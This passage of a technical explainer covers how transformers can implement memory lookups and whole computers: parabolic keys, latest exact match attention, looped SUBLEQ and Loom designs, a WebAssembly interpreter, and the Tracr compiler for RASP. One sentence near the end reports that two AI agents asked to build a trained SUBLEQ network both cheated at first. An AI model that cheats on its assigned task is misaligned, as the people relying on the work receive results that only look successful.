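The term $i^2$ is the same for every key, so it drops out of the softmax. The remaining score is a parabola in $j$ with its peak at $j=i$. For $i=5$, keys 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. Two coordinates are enough for any number of addresses. The leak hardly depends on how many addresses there are, because scores fall increasingly fast with distance. With one entry per address and a multiplier of 10, the leak is about $2e^{-10}$, or 9 parts in 100,000. This is much more than with the binary code, because the right address now scores only 1 more than its neighbors.

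Rounding limits how many addresses this method can handle. The correct key outscores its nearest neighbors by only 1, while the scores grow with the square of the address. Just above address 4,096, they become too large for 32-bit floats to represent every whole number. On hardware that rounds each product to 32 bits, a query for address 4,097 gives keys 4,096, 4,097 and 4,098 the same score of 16,785,408, so the head returns the average of three cells. In bfloat16, the key for address 17 is wrong because the format can't represent 289 and rounds it to 288. Binary addresses avoid these large numbers, since addresses up to 4,097 take 13 coordinates and their unscaled scores never exceed 13.

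Scaling the keys to a fixed length does not remove the problem. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* does this in its fixed-width models, which store a number $v$ as $(v, 1, -v, -1)$ divided by $\sqrt{v^2+1}$. All entries lie between −1 and 1, but the vectors for neighbouring addresses point in almost the same direction. For addresses up to $T$, the guaranteed margin by which an exact match outscores any other address is $1/(4(T^2+1)^2)$, which is about $2.5\times10^{-13}$ for $T=1{,}000$. The proof therefore lets the precision grow with the length of the input.

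Parabolic keys have two advantages that can outweigh this, one of which is speed. Because the scores rise to a single peak and then fall, a program can find the peak without scoring every key, by repeatedly comparing two candidates and discarding a third of the range. This works only if the head needs just the best match. The company Percepta used parabolic keys in an interpreter that it compiled into a transformer in March 2026, and *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes an independent rebuild. At 50,000 entries, the search made lookups 35 times faster.

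The other advantage is that the query can be a number the network has just computed. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) use this to count in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*. A head that attends equally to all $i$ positions so far can only return an average, such as the fraction $C/i$ of them that are 1s. The next layer uses $(C/i, 1/i)$ as its query. This is $(C, 1)$ divided by $i$, so the parabola still peaks at position $C$. If each position's value is its own index, the head returns $C$. Dividing the query by $i$ also divides the top score's lead by $i$, so the multiplier has to be larger to compensate.

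### Ties, missing addresses and repeated writes

If two positions hold the wanted address, they get equal scores whatever the multiplier, so the head averages their contents. This does no harm if both hold the same bit, but a +1 and a −1 average to 0, which represents neither bit. Brösamle and Eckstein design their attention heads so that positions tied for the best score always carry the same value.

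If the wanted address is missing, the head returns a blend of the values stored at the nearest addresses, which are the two neighbours when addresses lie on a parabola. The builder can prevent this in the same way as in the earlier hand-built induction head, by making the head attend to the start marker when nothing matches. The marker gets a score of $w-1$ for every query, halfway between a match and the best mismatch, and a value of zero. However, this halves the match's lead over the next-highest score. At $c=10$, the marker receives $e^{-10}$ of the attention even when the address is present, about 2,000 times the leak in the ten-bit example.

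Repeated writes are harder to handle. A decoder cannot change an earlier token, so a program that updates a value has to append another record with the same address, and later reads must return the most recent one. A natural solution is to add a small bonus that favours recent positions. Yang and colleagues analyse a version in which position $j$ of $n$ gets a bonus of $j/(2n)$. The bonus never exceeds ½, so it cannot outweigh a real match, which scores at least 1 higher than any non-match. But two matches in adjacent positions differ by only $1/(2n)$, so the multiplier needed to separate them grows in proportion to $n$. Their construction needs a multiplier of about 6,000 for a thousand tokens. If the final length is not known in advance, they use a bonus of $-1/j$ instead, and the multiplier rises to 3 million.

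Brösamle and Eckstein avoid such large weights by using more layers. Their network finds the latest match by binary search, which takes one layer for each bit of the position. A million tokens therefore need 20 layers, and the rounding MLPs double that to 40.

### Latest exact match attention

Brösamle changes the attention rule instead. In latest exact match attention, a head converts every coordinate of its queries and keys to +1 or −1 by taking the sign. The output at position $i$ is then the value $v_\ell$ at the latest earlier position with an identical key,

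$$\ell=\max\{\,j<i : k_j=q_i\,\}$$

or a vector of zeros if there is no such position. There is no multiplier and no leak. The rule also settles all three awkward cases: the latest match wins a tie, a newer record replaces an older one, and a missing address returns zeros.

The simulated computer from the previous section reads its registers and memory this way. Each write appears in the token sequence as a record with a type, an address and a value. The type is an extra bit in the key, +1 for memory and −1 for a register. The records below come from a three-bit program that loads cell 1 into register 0, doubles it and writes it back.

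| Record | Written to | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | memory cell 0 | +1, −1, −1, −1 | 1 |
| 2 | memory cell 1 | +1, −1, −1, +1 | 2 |
| 3 | register 1 | −1, −1, −1, +1 | 1 |
| 4 | register 0 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 2 |
| 5 | register 0 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 4 |
| 6 | memory cell 1 | +1, −1, −1, +1 | 4 |

A read of register 0 matches records 4 and 5 and returns the later value, 4. A read of register 1 returns 1 and ignores memory cell 1, which has the same address but a different type bit. Register 2 has no record, so it reads as 0. Ordinary software can run such a head with a dictionary, using one lookup and one insertion per token, so the computation per token does not grow with the length of the context.

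The rule has no useful gradient, since a small change in a weight usually doesn't change any sign or match. To train models with it, Brösamle computes the output with the exact signs but the gradient with the slope of a smooth curve. For the matching, he starts with a soft rule that works backwards from the most recent position, giving each position a share of the remaining attention that depends on how well its key fits the query. This rule gradually hardens during training. Starting with the hard rule fails because almost no query matches any key at first, so the heads output zeros.

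This worked on a small recall task, in which a two-layer model read pairs of tokens and then named the partner of each first token. Brösamle trained the model on sequences of only eight pairs, and it was almost perfect on sequences of 4,096 pairs. It had learned the same two-step induction circuit that a builder would write by hand. A softmax model also learned that circuit after training on gradually longer sequences, but it put some attention on irrelevant tokens.

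Language modelling went less well. Brösamle trained models of 29 million to 834 million parameters on web text, and those with 77 million or more only matched softmax models 55 to 57% their size. They were also clearly worse at recalling rare phrases from earlier in a document, though over long distances they made better use of earlier occurrences than gated DeltaNet, which compresses the context into a fixed-size memory. About 10% of the heads in the largest model never found a match. The soft rule probably didn't cause the weaker results, because a 77-million-parameter model that kept it throughout, with unrounded queries and keys, did slightly better than softmax. Brösamle regards the training method as a first attempt, so the results are only weak evidence of how good such models could become.

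### Hard attention in proofs, soft attention in practice

Most proofs about what transformers can compute assume hard attention, where only the highest-scoring positions count. Some versions take the leftmost or rightmost of these positions, while others average them. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that proofs assume hard attention because softmax makes the models difficult to analyse. Averaging hard attention is also the limit of softmax as the multiplier on the scores goes to infinity, so it looks like a harmless simplification.

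Yang and Chiang, in *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), point out that results for hard attention do not automatically carry over to softmax attention, because softmax can only approximate a weight of zero. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025), call hard attention "a rather unrealistic assumption" and add that it does not guarantee that training can find the solution.

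Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that in a softmax transformer with fixed weights, bounded position vectors and no layer normalisation, changing one token in an input of $n$ tokens changes any output by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$. The leakage calculation shows why. At $c=10$, about 485 million near-miss positions would together get as much attention as the right one, so with a fixed multiplier, every lookup fails if the context is long enough. Yang and colleagues list four ways to avoid this: a multiplier that grows with the input, rounding, layer normalisation, and position vectors that grow without limit.

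They also show that if the best score in a network with averaging hard attention always leads by at least $\gamma$, softmax can reproduce the output closely with a multiplier of order $1/\gamma$ times a logarithm. For binary addresses $\gamma$ is constant, so the multiplier grows only logarithmically. For a construction whose lead shrinks as $1/n^2$, it grows a little faster than $n^2$. The constant in this bound increases exponentially with the number of layers, because each layer passes on the errors of the one before unless something rounds them off. The objection is therefore serious for proofs that rely on tiny score differences but weak for those that match binary addresses.

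Brösamle and Eckstein use this to simulate Turing machines with ordinary softmax attention and rounded numbers, provided the network can write intermediate steps as tokens. Their network has a maximum context length. A longer context needs a larger network, but depth and width grow only with the logarithm of the maximum length.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a single softmax network, with scores multiplied by $\log n$, can simulate a counter machine on inputs of every length. A counter machine is a simple computer whose memory consists of a few whole numbers that it can change and compare with zero. Simulating one suits softmax better than looking up single cells, because softmax is good at averaging over many positions and can compare counts that way. For arbitrary inputs, they also have to add a term to the scores that depends on the relative positions of the two tokens. The proof shows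 that the simulation is possible in principle, but as Brösamle and Eckstein note, it takes exponentially more steps than the machine it simulates, so it is not a practical way to read memory.

Neither result shows that gradient descent would find such weights. Brösamle and Eckstein tested one prediction of their theory by training small transformers to imitate a search algorithm for Sudoku. Six-layer models failed on long solutions of up to 16,384 tokens. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, although older proofs, which store positions as high-precision numbers, suggest that more precision should help. Adding two layers, as Brösamle and Eckstein's construction suggests, solved the problem. This is only modest evidence that trained models are limited in the same way as the hand-built ones, because it comes from a single task and extra layers help with many things.

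## How do registers, flags and lookups make a working computer?

To run a program, a network needs registers, flags and lookups, along with a program counter, which is a register holding the address of the next instruction, and a way to apply the same weights repeatedly. Giannou and colleagues combined all of these in their 2023 looped transformer, which executes one instruction on each pass through its layers.

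Their network takes in a matrix with one column per position, and each pass returns the same matrix with a few entries changed. It has no vocabulary and predicts no tokens. The columns fall into three groups: a scratchpad where the calculation happens, a memory with one number per column, and the program, with one instruction per column. Without the loop, the network would need more layers for every extra line of code.

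### Why one instruction is enough

The network knows a single instruction, SUBLEQ ("subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero"). It takes three addresses, $a$, $b$ and $c$:

$$\text{mem}[b]\leftarrow\text{mem}[b]-\text{mem}[a];\qquad\text{if mem}[b]\le 0,\ \text{go to instruction }c$$

If the result is positive, the program continues with the next instruction. Addition takes three of these instructions and a spare cell $Z$ that holds 0. Here $x$ is 3 and $y$ is 4. Every $c$ is the address of the following instruction, so the program goes there whether or not it jumps.

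| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| SUBLEQ $x$, $Z$, next | $Z = 0-3 = -3$ |
| SUBLEQ $Z$, $y$, next | $y = 4-(-3) = 7$ |
| SUBLEQ $Z$, $Z$, next | $Z = 0$ |

The last line always gives 0, so changing its $c$ makes it an unconditional jump. SUBLEQ $Z$, $x$, $c$ leaves $x$ unchanged and jumps if $x$ is zero or negative. Subtracting a cell that holds −1 adds 1. A counter machine, the simple computer in Jiang and colleagues' proof, needs only these operations, and it can run any program if its numbers can grow without limit. A network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so, like any physical computer, it can run only the programs that fit in its memory.

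A pass begins with one head that fetches the instruction and continues with two heads that fetch the operands. The MLPs then negate $\text{mem}[a]$ by flipping its bits and adding 1, and add the result to $\text{mem}[b]$. Another head writes the sum back. A flag $f$ is 1 if the result is negative or zero and 0 otherwise, and it chooses the next program counter bit by bit:

$$p_{\text{new}}=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_{+1}-f)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_c-(1-f))-1$$

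Here $p_{+1}$ is a bit of the incremented counter and $p_c$ is the same bit of the jump target, both in the plus-minus-one code. When $f=1$, the first term is 0 for either value of $p_{+1}$, and the rest reduces to $p_c$. When $f=0$, the whole expression reduces to $p_{+1}$. A program stops when it reaches an instruction that subtracts 0 from a cell holding −1 and jumps to itself, because further passes then change nothing.

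Giannou and colleagues count nine layers for the whole cycle, while Turkcan counts ten in the same design. A more general version replaces subtraction with a choice of built-in functions, such as matrix multiplication. With 13 layers, it can invert matrices approximately or train a small neural network by gradient descent inside the loop.

### Loom: 22 instructions in eight layers

SUBLEQ programs are long, since even an addition takes three instructions. Turkcan's Loom has 22 instructions and only eight layers, and comes with a compiler for a subset of C. In the standard version, the state is a matrix of 155 rows and 1,024 columns, with 32 columns for scratchpad, 64 for memory cells of eight bits each, and 928 for instructions. The network has 4.7 million parameters, 99.9% of which are zero.

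Besides the loop, it differs from an ordinary language model in having no causal mask, so the scratchpad can attend to instructions in later columns. Its MLPs also have separate constants for each column, whereas an ordinary MLP uses the same ones in every column. That is presumably why the model file roughly doubles in size, from 7.4 to 16 to 29 megabytes, each time the number of columns doubles.

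Loom saves layers by turning every instruction into a subtraction. The second layer prepares two operands, and a layer shared by all instructions subtracts one from the other. In the table, "cell $b$" means the content of the cell at address $b$.

| Instructions | Operand | Minus |
|---|---|---|
| SUBLEQ | cell $b$ | cell $a$ |
| SUB | cell $b$ | cell $c$ |
| ADD | cell $b$ | the negative of cell $c$ |
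| INC, DEC (add or subtract 1) | cell $b$ | −1 or +1 |
| MOV, SWAP (copy, exchange) | cell $c$ | 0 |
| CMOV (copy if cell $b$ is negative) | cell $c$ or $b$ | 0 |
| AND, OR, XOR, SHL, SHR (logic, shifts) | the finished result | 0 |
| MULACC (one step of a multiplication) | cell $b$ doubled | the negative of cell $c$, or 0 |
| LOAD, FIND (indirect read, search) | the value or index found | 0 |
| STORE, JMP, JZ, JNZ, CMP, HALT | cell $b$ | 0 |

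Logic operations are simple enough to finish before the subtraction. AND, for instance, uses one neuron per bit to turn off each bit of cell $b$ where cell $c$ has a 0, plus one more neuron to set the other operand to zero.

To follow one pass through the layers, take a SUBLEQ instruction whose cell $a$ holds 5 and whose cell $b$ holds 2.

| Layer | Stage | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch | a head matches the program counter against the column addresses and brings in $a$, $b$ and $c$ |
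| 2 | Decode and read | three heads fetch the cells; the MLP sets up 2 − 5 |
| 3 | Indirect access | SUBLEQ needs none; the MLP rounds both operands to ±1 |
| 4 | Subtract | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| 5 | Write | cell $b$ receives −3 |
| 6 | Branch flag | −3 is not positive, so the flag turns on; the same MLP works out the counter plus 1 |
| 7 | Branch choice | the flag selects $c$ as the next instruction |
| 8 | Error correction | the MLP rounds memory and program counter to ±1 |

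Decoding in layer 2 depends on the size of $a$. Addresses below 32 belong to the scratchpad, which programs never use as data, so Loom uses values of $a$ from 0 to 20 as codes for the other 21 instructions. Each code has its own pattern-matching neurons.

Layer 3 exists because some addresses are unknown until layer 2 has finished. LOAD reads the cell whose number is stored in cell $c$, so it has to fetch that number and then use it for a second lookup. FIND instead compares a value with the memory's contents and returns the index of the match. If the value occurs twice, FIND returns the average of the two indices, which is useless, and the compiler doesn't check for this.

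Attention can only bring information to the position that attends, so layer 5 writes to memory by having the memory columns read from the scratchpad. Each column compares its own address with the address $b$ in the scratchpad, and the one that matches copies the result. The STORE instruction writes to a cell whose number the program has computed. Layer 2 replaces $b$ with the computed address, and layer 5 then writes to that cell as usual. STORE shortened Turkcan's Sudoku solver from 1,085 instructions to 284, because each write to a variable position in the 81-cell grid now takes four instructions instead of about 400, which were mostly branches for the individual cells.

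### The subtraction, bit by bit

Layer 4 uses the one-layer subtraction described earlier: for the bit with place value $P$, three pairs of neurons test the difference $D$ of the operands without their higher bits, and the result bit is twice the number of tests that succeed, minus 3. Four-bit numbers are enough for 2 − 5, with 2 as 0010 and 5 as 0101:

| $P$ | $D$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(D{+}P{+}1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(D{+}P)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(-D)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-D{-}1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(D{-}P{+}1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(D{-}P)$ | Result |
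|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 − 5 = −3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 8 | 2 − 5 = −3 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 | +1 |

The result is 1101, reading from the highest bit down. Loom stores signed numbers in two's complement, where the highest of four bits counts as −8, so 1101 means −8 + 4 + 1 = −3. The second pair of neurons handles the borrow by contributing 1 exactly when $D$ is negative. Loom produces all the bits at once because it calculates each one separately, using all the lower input bits.

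The tests are reliable only if the operand bits are exactly +1 and −1, but the bits drift. Softmax leakage and floating-point rounding cause some of this drift, and many lookups also return a mixture by design. The head in layer 1, like the reading head of Giannou and colleagues, matches both the target column and its own, so the instruction's bits arrive at about half their size and the MLP has to scale them back up. Turkcan notes that the three heads in layer 2 push operands further from ±1 than a single-instruction design would, so the operands are rounded just before the subtraction.

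Small errors are more dangerous in a loop than in a single pass, because each output becomes the next input. If every pass doubled an error of one part in ten million, the error would exceed 1 after 24 passes and could flip a bit. Turkcan's ray-casting game, in the style of the early shooter Wolfenstein, needs about 500 passes for one tick of the game clock. The rounding in layer 8 prevents errors from building up by removing them before the next instruction starts.

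Loom passed all 111 of Turkcan's tests, which include compiled programs of up to 1,000 steps, and its results matched those of an ordinary interpreter for the same instructions. Loom is very slow for a computer. One pass takes about 10 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, and each tick of Turkcan's Snake game takes 84 passes, or about 0.8 seconds. Another engine uses only the nonzero weights, of which there are about 8,000.

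### Writing the state out as tokens

A computer built into an ordinary decoder, which can't overwrite earlier positions, has to write its state down as text. Brösamle's network keeps a log, made up of the write records described earlier and every new value of the program counter. The earlier table of records came from a five-instruction program with three-bit numbers. In full, the program and its transcript look like this, with every digit a separate token:

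| Instruction | Tokens |
|---|---|
| (input: one number, 2) | mem 000 : 001 # mem 001 : 010 |
| (start) | # pc 000 |
| 0: put 1 in register 1 | step reg 001 : 001 # pc 001 |
| 1: load the cell that register 1 points to into register 0 | step reg 000 : 010 # pc 010 |
| 2: add register 0 to itself | step reg 000 : 100 # pc 011 |
| 3: store register 0 in the cell that register 1 points to | step mem 001 : 100 # pc 100 |
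| 4: halt | step, then a marker that opens the output |
| (output: one number, 4) | mem 000 : 001 # mem 001 : 100, then an end marker |

Cell 0 holds the length of the input, which is why the first record contains a 1.

Nearly all the computation happens at the "step" tokens. At the "step" token for instruction 2, the first three layers collect the preceding digits, 010, into a register. Layer 4 has one neuron for each instruction of the program. The neuron for instruction 2 fires on a "step" token preceded by 010, sets the flag for addition and records which registers to read. Layer 5 looks up register 0 twice and gets 2 both times. The adder produces 4, and the last two layers assemble the new record and predict its first token, "reg". The next 13 positions only copy the assembled record from the "step" position and output it one token at a time, ending with the new program counter, after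 which the network predicts another "step".

For $w$-bit numbers, one instruction takes at most $3w+5$ tokens, which is 14 here and 197 for 64-bit numbers. The network has $2w+6$ layers, or 134 for 64-bit numbers.

*Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* examines how efficient this kind of simulation can be. Most older proofs simulate a Turing machine, which has no random access and must move along its tape one cell at a time to reach a distant memory cell. A program that takes $t$ steps on an ordinary computer can then take on the order of $t^2$ tokens. Ignoring constant factors, sorting a million numbers takes about 20 million steps on a machine with random access and up to 20 trillion on a Turing machine.

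Direct simulation avoids most of this. The paper's construction has a fixed number of layers and needs on the order of $w$ tokens per instruction, or $w^2$ if the program multiplies or divides. Any method that writes words out in a fixed alphabet needs at least on the order of $w$ tokens, because a $w$-bit number takes that many to write. Brösamle's network needs only on the order of $w$ tokens even for multiplication, but its depth grows with the word length because it handles one bit per layer.

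The log never gets shorter, so a loop that updates its counter a million times leaves a million records in the text, although only the last one matters. Under Brösamle's attention rule, the old records take up little storage because the dictionaries grow with the number of cells the program uses, not with its running time. A standard softmax model would keep every record and score all of them at each new token.

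### Percepta's WebAssembly interpreter

In Brösamle's network the program is part of the weights, so running a new program requires new weights. A network can instead have an interpreter in its weights and take the program as input. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes such a network, built at the company Percepta. The network interprets WebAssembly, a low-level code that compilers can produce from C and C++. Percepta's blog page, *Field Notes* (2026), advertises the network as running arbitrary C programs for millions of steps.

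The network has seven layers, 36 stream coordinates and 18 two-dimensional heads per layer. Going by the code in the post, it has about 64,000 weights, not counting the vocabulary tables and position vectors. A prompt to add 3 and 5 contains four instructions: push 3 onto a stack, push 5, add, and output. The network then writes a trace of the values 3, 5 and 8, along with the changes in stack height (+1, +1 and −1). No instruction takes more than five tokens.

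The trace doesn't have to contain the stack height. An averaging head returns the mean change, ⅓ in the example, and multiplying it by the number of entries, three, gives a height of 1. The program counter comes from a running sum of the same kind. Values on the stack and in memory come from lookups with parabolic keys. Because each key has only two dimensions, the best match is always a corner of the outline around all the keys, and software that maintains this outline can find it in time that grows with the logarithm of the trace length.

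Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and a correct solution to a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. He argues that running code inside the model is transparent because every intermediate step appears in the output, whereas an external tool returns only an answer. This argument is weak because an external interpreter can print the same trace.

Percepta's post came without code or weights, as austegard.com points out. An AI coding agent directed by a software architect did most of the work on the rebuild described there, which has 12 instructions and 964 parameters. On every test program, its traces matched those of an ordinary interpreter token for token. This supports the central idea, but the rebuild is much simpler than WebAssembly, which has about 200 instructions, and it doesn't confirm Percepta's speed or scale.

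Readers were harsher in *Executing programs inside transformers with exponentially faster inference* (2026), a thread that the user u1hcw9nx opened on the forum Hacker News. One complained that the post compares the network with slower attention, when its real competitor is a language model that writes a program and runs it on a normal processor, which will always be faster. Others attacked a claim, quoted in the thread, that gradients can flow through the execution, so that the interpreter could become a trainable part of a larger model. One commenter pointed out that hard attention has no useful gradient, and that the usual workaround, an approximate gradient, would not get the fast lookup during training. Defenders in the thread were less interested in the interpreter than in a model that could switch to a kind of attention that needs much less computation for mechanical work.

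The post is also vague about where the weights came from. It says in one place that the model "learns" an interpreter and in another that Percepta built machinery to compile the weights. Turkcan's project page lists their origin as "Constructed or trained, unspecified". Compilation fits the rest of the post better, including its proposal to compile further programs into weights.

### Where the program sits and how the cost grows

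| Design | Program | State | Work per instruction | As the run gets longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giannou and colleagues | state matrix | same matrix | one pass, 9 layers | cost per pass stays the same |
| Turkcan | state matrix | same matrix | one pass, 8 layers | cost per pass stays the same |
| Brösamle | weights | token log | up to $3w+5$ tokens | cost per token stays the same |
| Tzamos | prompt | token trace | up to 5 tokens | cost per lookup grows logarithmically |

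In the last column, the entries for the two designs that write tokens are based on the special lookup methods. With standard attention, the computation per token grows in proportion to the length of the text, so a run ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much computation.

A looped computer can run forever without using more memory, but its memory is small: Loom's standard version has 64 memory cells, and its largest has 224. A program that needs more requires a wider matrix and new weights. Designs that write tokens can have as many memory cells as they have distinct addresses, and they leave a complete record of the run. Loom leaves only the final matrix unless someone saves the intermediate ones.

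The token designs are also closer to how language models work. A reasoning model that writes intermediate steps before its answer uses text as memory in much the same way. Loom resembles an ordinary decoder much less, because its computations never pass through a vocabulary and every column can attend to every other. Anyone putting either kind of processor inside a pretrained language model would have to fit it around weights that already do something else.

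### Do such weights turn up in training?

Each of these constructions proves that suitable weights exist for a transformer of a stated size, and anyone can check them by running the network. For example, a transformer with eight layers is deep enough to run a Sudoku solver in a loop. The stated sizes are only upper limits on the size needed, though, and a smaller network might do as well.

Writing such weights by hand doesn't show whether gradient descent would find them. Giannou and colleagues speculate that models such as GPT-3 might contain similar subroutines, but warn that their design "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained".

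The rebuild on austegard.com includes an attempt to train the same kind of network on execution traces instead of compiling it. The trained model learned to fetch both operands from the stack perfectly, but could not reliably add them. Starting with easy examples raised the number of flawless traces from 0 to 39 out of 50. Everything worked immediately when the project went back to compiled weights, so the architecture was not the obstacle, at least for these programs. This is weak evidence about training in general, because the models were tiny and ran in ten-minute sessions without a graphics processor.

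*Can You Train a Computer?*, by dimitrisp, describes a looped transformer whose weights gradient descent did find. It carries out single SUBLEQ steps over a limited memory and, when looped, runs programs that it never saw in training, including division and square roots, with more than 99.5% accuracy. dimitrisp asked two AI agents to build it. Both cheated at first, and one succeeded after some nudging. Turkcan cites a 2025 proof by Back de Luca and colleagues that two-layer networks can learn to carry out binary addition, multiplication and a close relative of SUBLEQ exactly. The proof relies on an idealised account of training that applies to very wide networks.

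The two experiments differ in what the network had to learn. A SUBLEQ machine has one instruction, and each training example gave the network the complete state before and after a single step. The model on austegard.com had to work out the state from a growing trace, select among several instructions and do the arithmetic, and addition was only a small part of what it was trained to predict. This may explain why the outcomes differed, but nobody has tested it by changing one factor at a time.

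## How does a compiler turn a readable program into weights?

Turkcan's compiler for Loom translates C into a list of instructions, which the network executes one at a time using the same weights for every program. The compiler in *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) instead computes new weights for each program. The layers of the resulting transformer carry out the steps of the program, so it needs no program counter or loop. This only works if every operation in the source language has a counterpart in a transformer.

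### RASP, a language with a transformer's limits

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced such a language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value for each input position. A program starts with two sequences, `tokens` (the input itself) and `indices` (0, 1, 2 and so on), and derives all others with a handful of operations.

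| Operation | Example | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| tokens, indices | "hey" gives h, e, y and 0, 1, 2 | embedding |
| elementwise function | indices + 1 gives 1, 2, 3 | MLP |
| select(keys, queries, test) | select(indices, indices, <) picks all earlier positions | QK circuit |
| aggregate(selector, values) | with that selector and the values 1, 2, 3, the averages are 0, 1, 1.5 | OV circuit |
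| selector_width(selector) | for "hello", counting equal tokens gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 | a head and an MLP |

*Select* compares every pair of positions and returns a square table of true-or-false values, with a row for each query and a column for each key. *Aggregate* averages the values at the selected positions in each row, or returns 0 if there are none. *Selector width* counts the selected positions in each row.

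To reverse "hey", for example, position $i$ has to select position $n-1-i$, where $n$ is the length of the input. Position 0 selects position 2 and copies the "y". No position holds $n$ at the start, so the model has to compute it first. An attention head averages, over all positions, a sequence that is 1 at index 0 and 0 elsewhere. The average is ⅓, and an MLP inverts it to get 3. Reversal therefore takes two layers, one to compute the length and one to move the letters.

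RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't repeat a step an arbitrary number of times. Weiss and colleagues' compiler works out how many layers and heads a program needs and draws the flow of information between them, but it doesn't produce weights. Tracr added that step two years later.

### Compiling a three-line program

Lindner and colleagues' main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x". The program has three lines:

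| Line | Value for the input x a c x | Becomes |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1, 0, 0, 1 | an MLP |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | each position selects itself and everything before it | a QK circuit |
| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | 1, ½, ⅓, ½ | an OV circuit |

Tracr first traces the program into a graph, in which is_x depends on tokens, and frac_prevs depends on is_x and prevs. It then works out which values each variable can take, a finite set because the vocabulary and the maximum length are fixed. With the vocabulary {x, y} and at most three tokens, frac_prevs can only be 0, ⅓, ½, ⅔ or 1. Because the compiler finds these values with simple rules, it sometimes lists ones that never occur, which wastes coordinates but is otherwise harmless.

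It needs these lists because, by default, it stores variables as one-hot fields, which Lindner and colleagues call the categorical encoding. The numerical encoding instead stores a variable as a single number in one coordinate. The programmer has to choose an encoding for each variable based on what attention will do with it. Averaging the numbers 1 and 0 gives ½, which is what the fraction program needs, but averaging two different one-hot vectors gives ½ in two coordinates, which doesn't represent any value. A head can therefore copy a categorical variable only if it never selects more than one position.

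Keys and queries, on the other hand, have to be categorical. If both are one-hot, the score for a query and a key is a single entry of the QK matrix, so Tracr can compile any test on two values by writing its truth table into that matrix. For prevs, with rows for the query's index and columns for the key's, the table is

$$W_Q^\top W_K = 100\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0&0\\1&1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

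on the five index coordinates. The factor 100 makes softmax attention almost exactly hard. One further entry gives the start marker a score of 50 for every query, halfway between selected and unselected positions. When the query is "a", at index 1, the "x" before it and the "a" itself both score 100 and get half the attention each, while the start marker gets about $10^{-22}$. The OV circuit has a single nonzero entry, a 1 that carries is_x into frac_prevs.

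Tracr translates each node of the graph separately, using a library of ready-made blocks, and then assigns the blocks to layers. The longest path from the input to a node limits how late a layer the node can be placed in, and other heuristics combine blocks that can run in parallel. Lindner and colleagues note that the resulting schedule is always correct but not always the shortest. In this example, the MLP that computes is_x must come before the attention head, but each transformer layer starts with attention. The compiled network therefore has two layers, and the attention in the first and the MLP in the second are unused.

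Finally, Tracr gives every variable its own coordinates and fills in the matrices. It does this in an intermediate language called Craft, in which coordinates have names instead of numbers, much as assembly language gives names to machine instructions. The fraction program needs 14 coordinates: frac_prevs, five for the indices, is_x, a constant 1, and six for the tokens (a, b, start marker, c, padding, x). In that order, the vector at "a" begins as

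$$(0,\;\;0,1,0,0,0,\;\;0,\;\;1,\;\;1,0,0,0,0,0)$$

Twelve of the coordinates never change after the embedding. The other two, is_x and frac_prevs, develop as follows:

| is_x, frac_prevs | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| After attention 1 (idle) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| After MLP 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| After attention 2 | 1, 1 | 0, ½ | 0, ⅓ | 1, ½ |
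| After MLP 2 (idle) | 1, 1 | 0, ½ | 0, ⅓ | 1, ½ |

A person writing these weights by hand would probably use one layer. The token coordinate for "x" already holds 1 where the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere, the same values that is_x holds after MLP 1, so the head could average that coordinate directly, without the MLP. Tracr includes the MLP because it translates each line without checking how neighbouring lines store their values.

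Longer programs can use the idle parts. Lindner and colleagues' program for checking brackets subtracts the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening ones. It also compiles to two layers, because Tracr computes both fractions in parallel and subtracts them in the second MLP.

### What Tracr leaves out of RASP

A selector in RASP can select nothing, but softmax attention must always attend to at least one position. Compiled models therefore always need a start marker, according to the documentation of DeepMind's *Tracr*. The marker plays the same role in the hand-built induction head.

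The marker also lets a program count using an attention head and the MLP that follows it. To sort the numbers 3, 5, 4, 2, a program counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, and that count is the number's sorted position. For the 5, a head attends equally to the three smaller numbers and the start marker. It copies a 1 from the marker and a 0 from each of the others, so it returns their average, ¼. In general, a head that selects $w$ positions besides the marker returns $x = 1/(1+w)$. The next MLP computes $1/x-1$, which is 3 here, and another head then moves the 5 to index 3.

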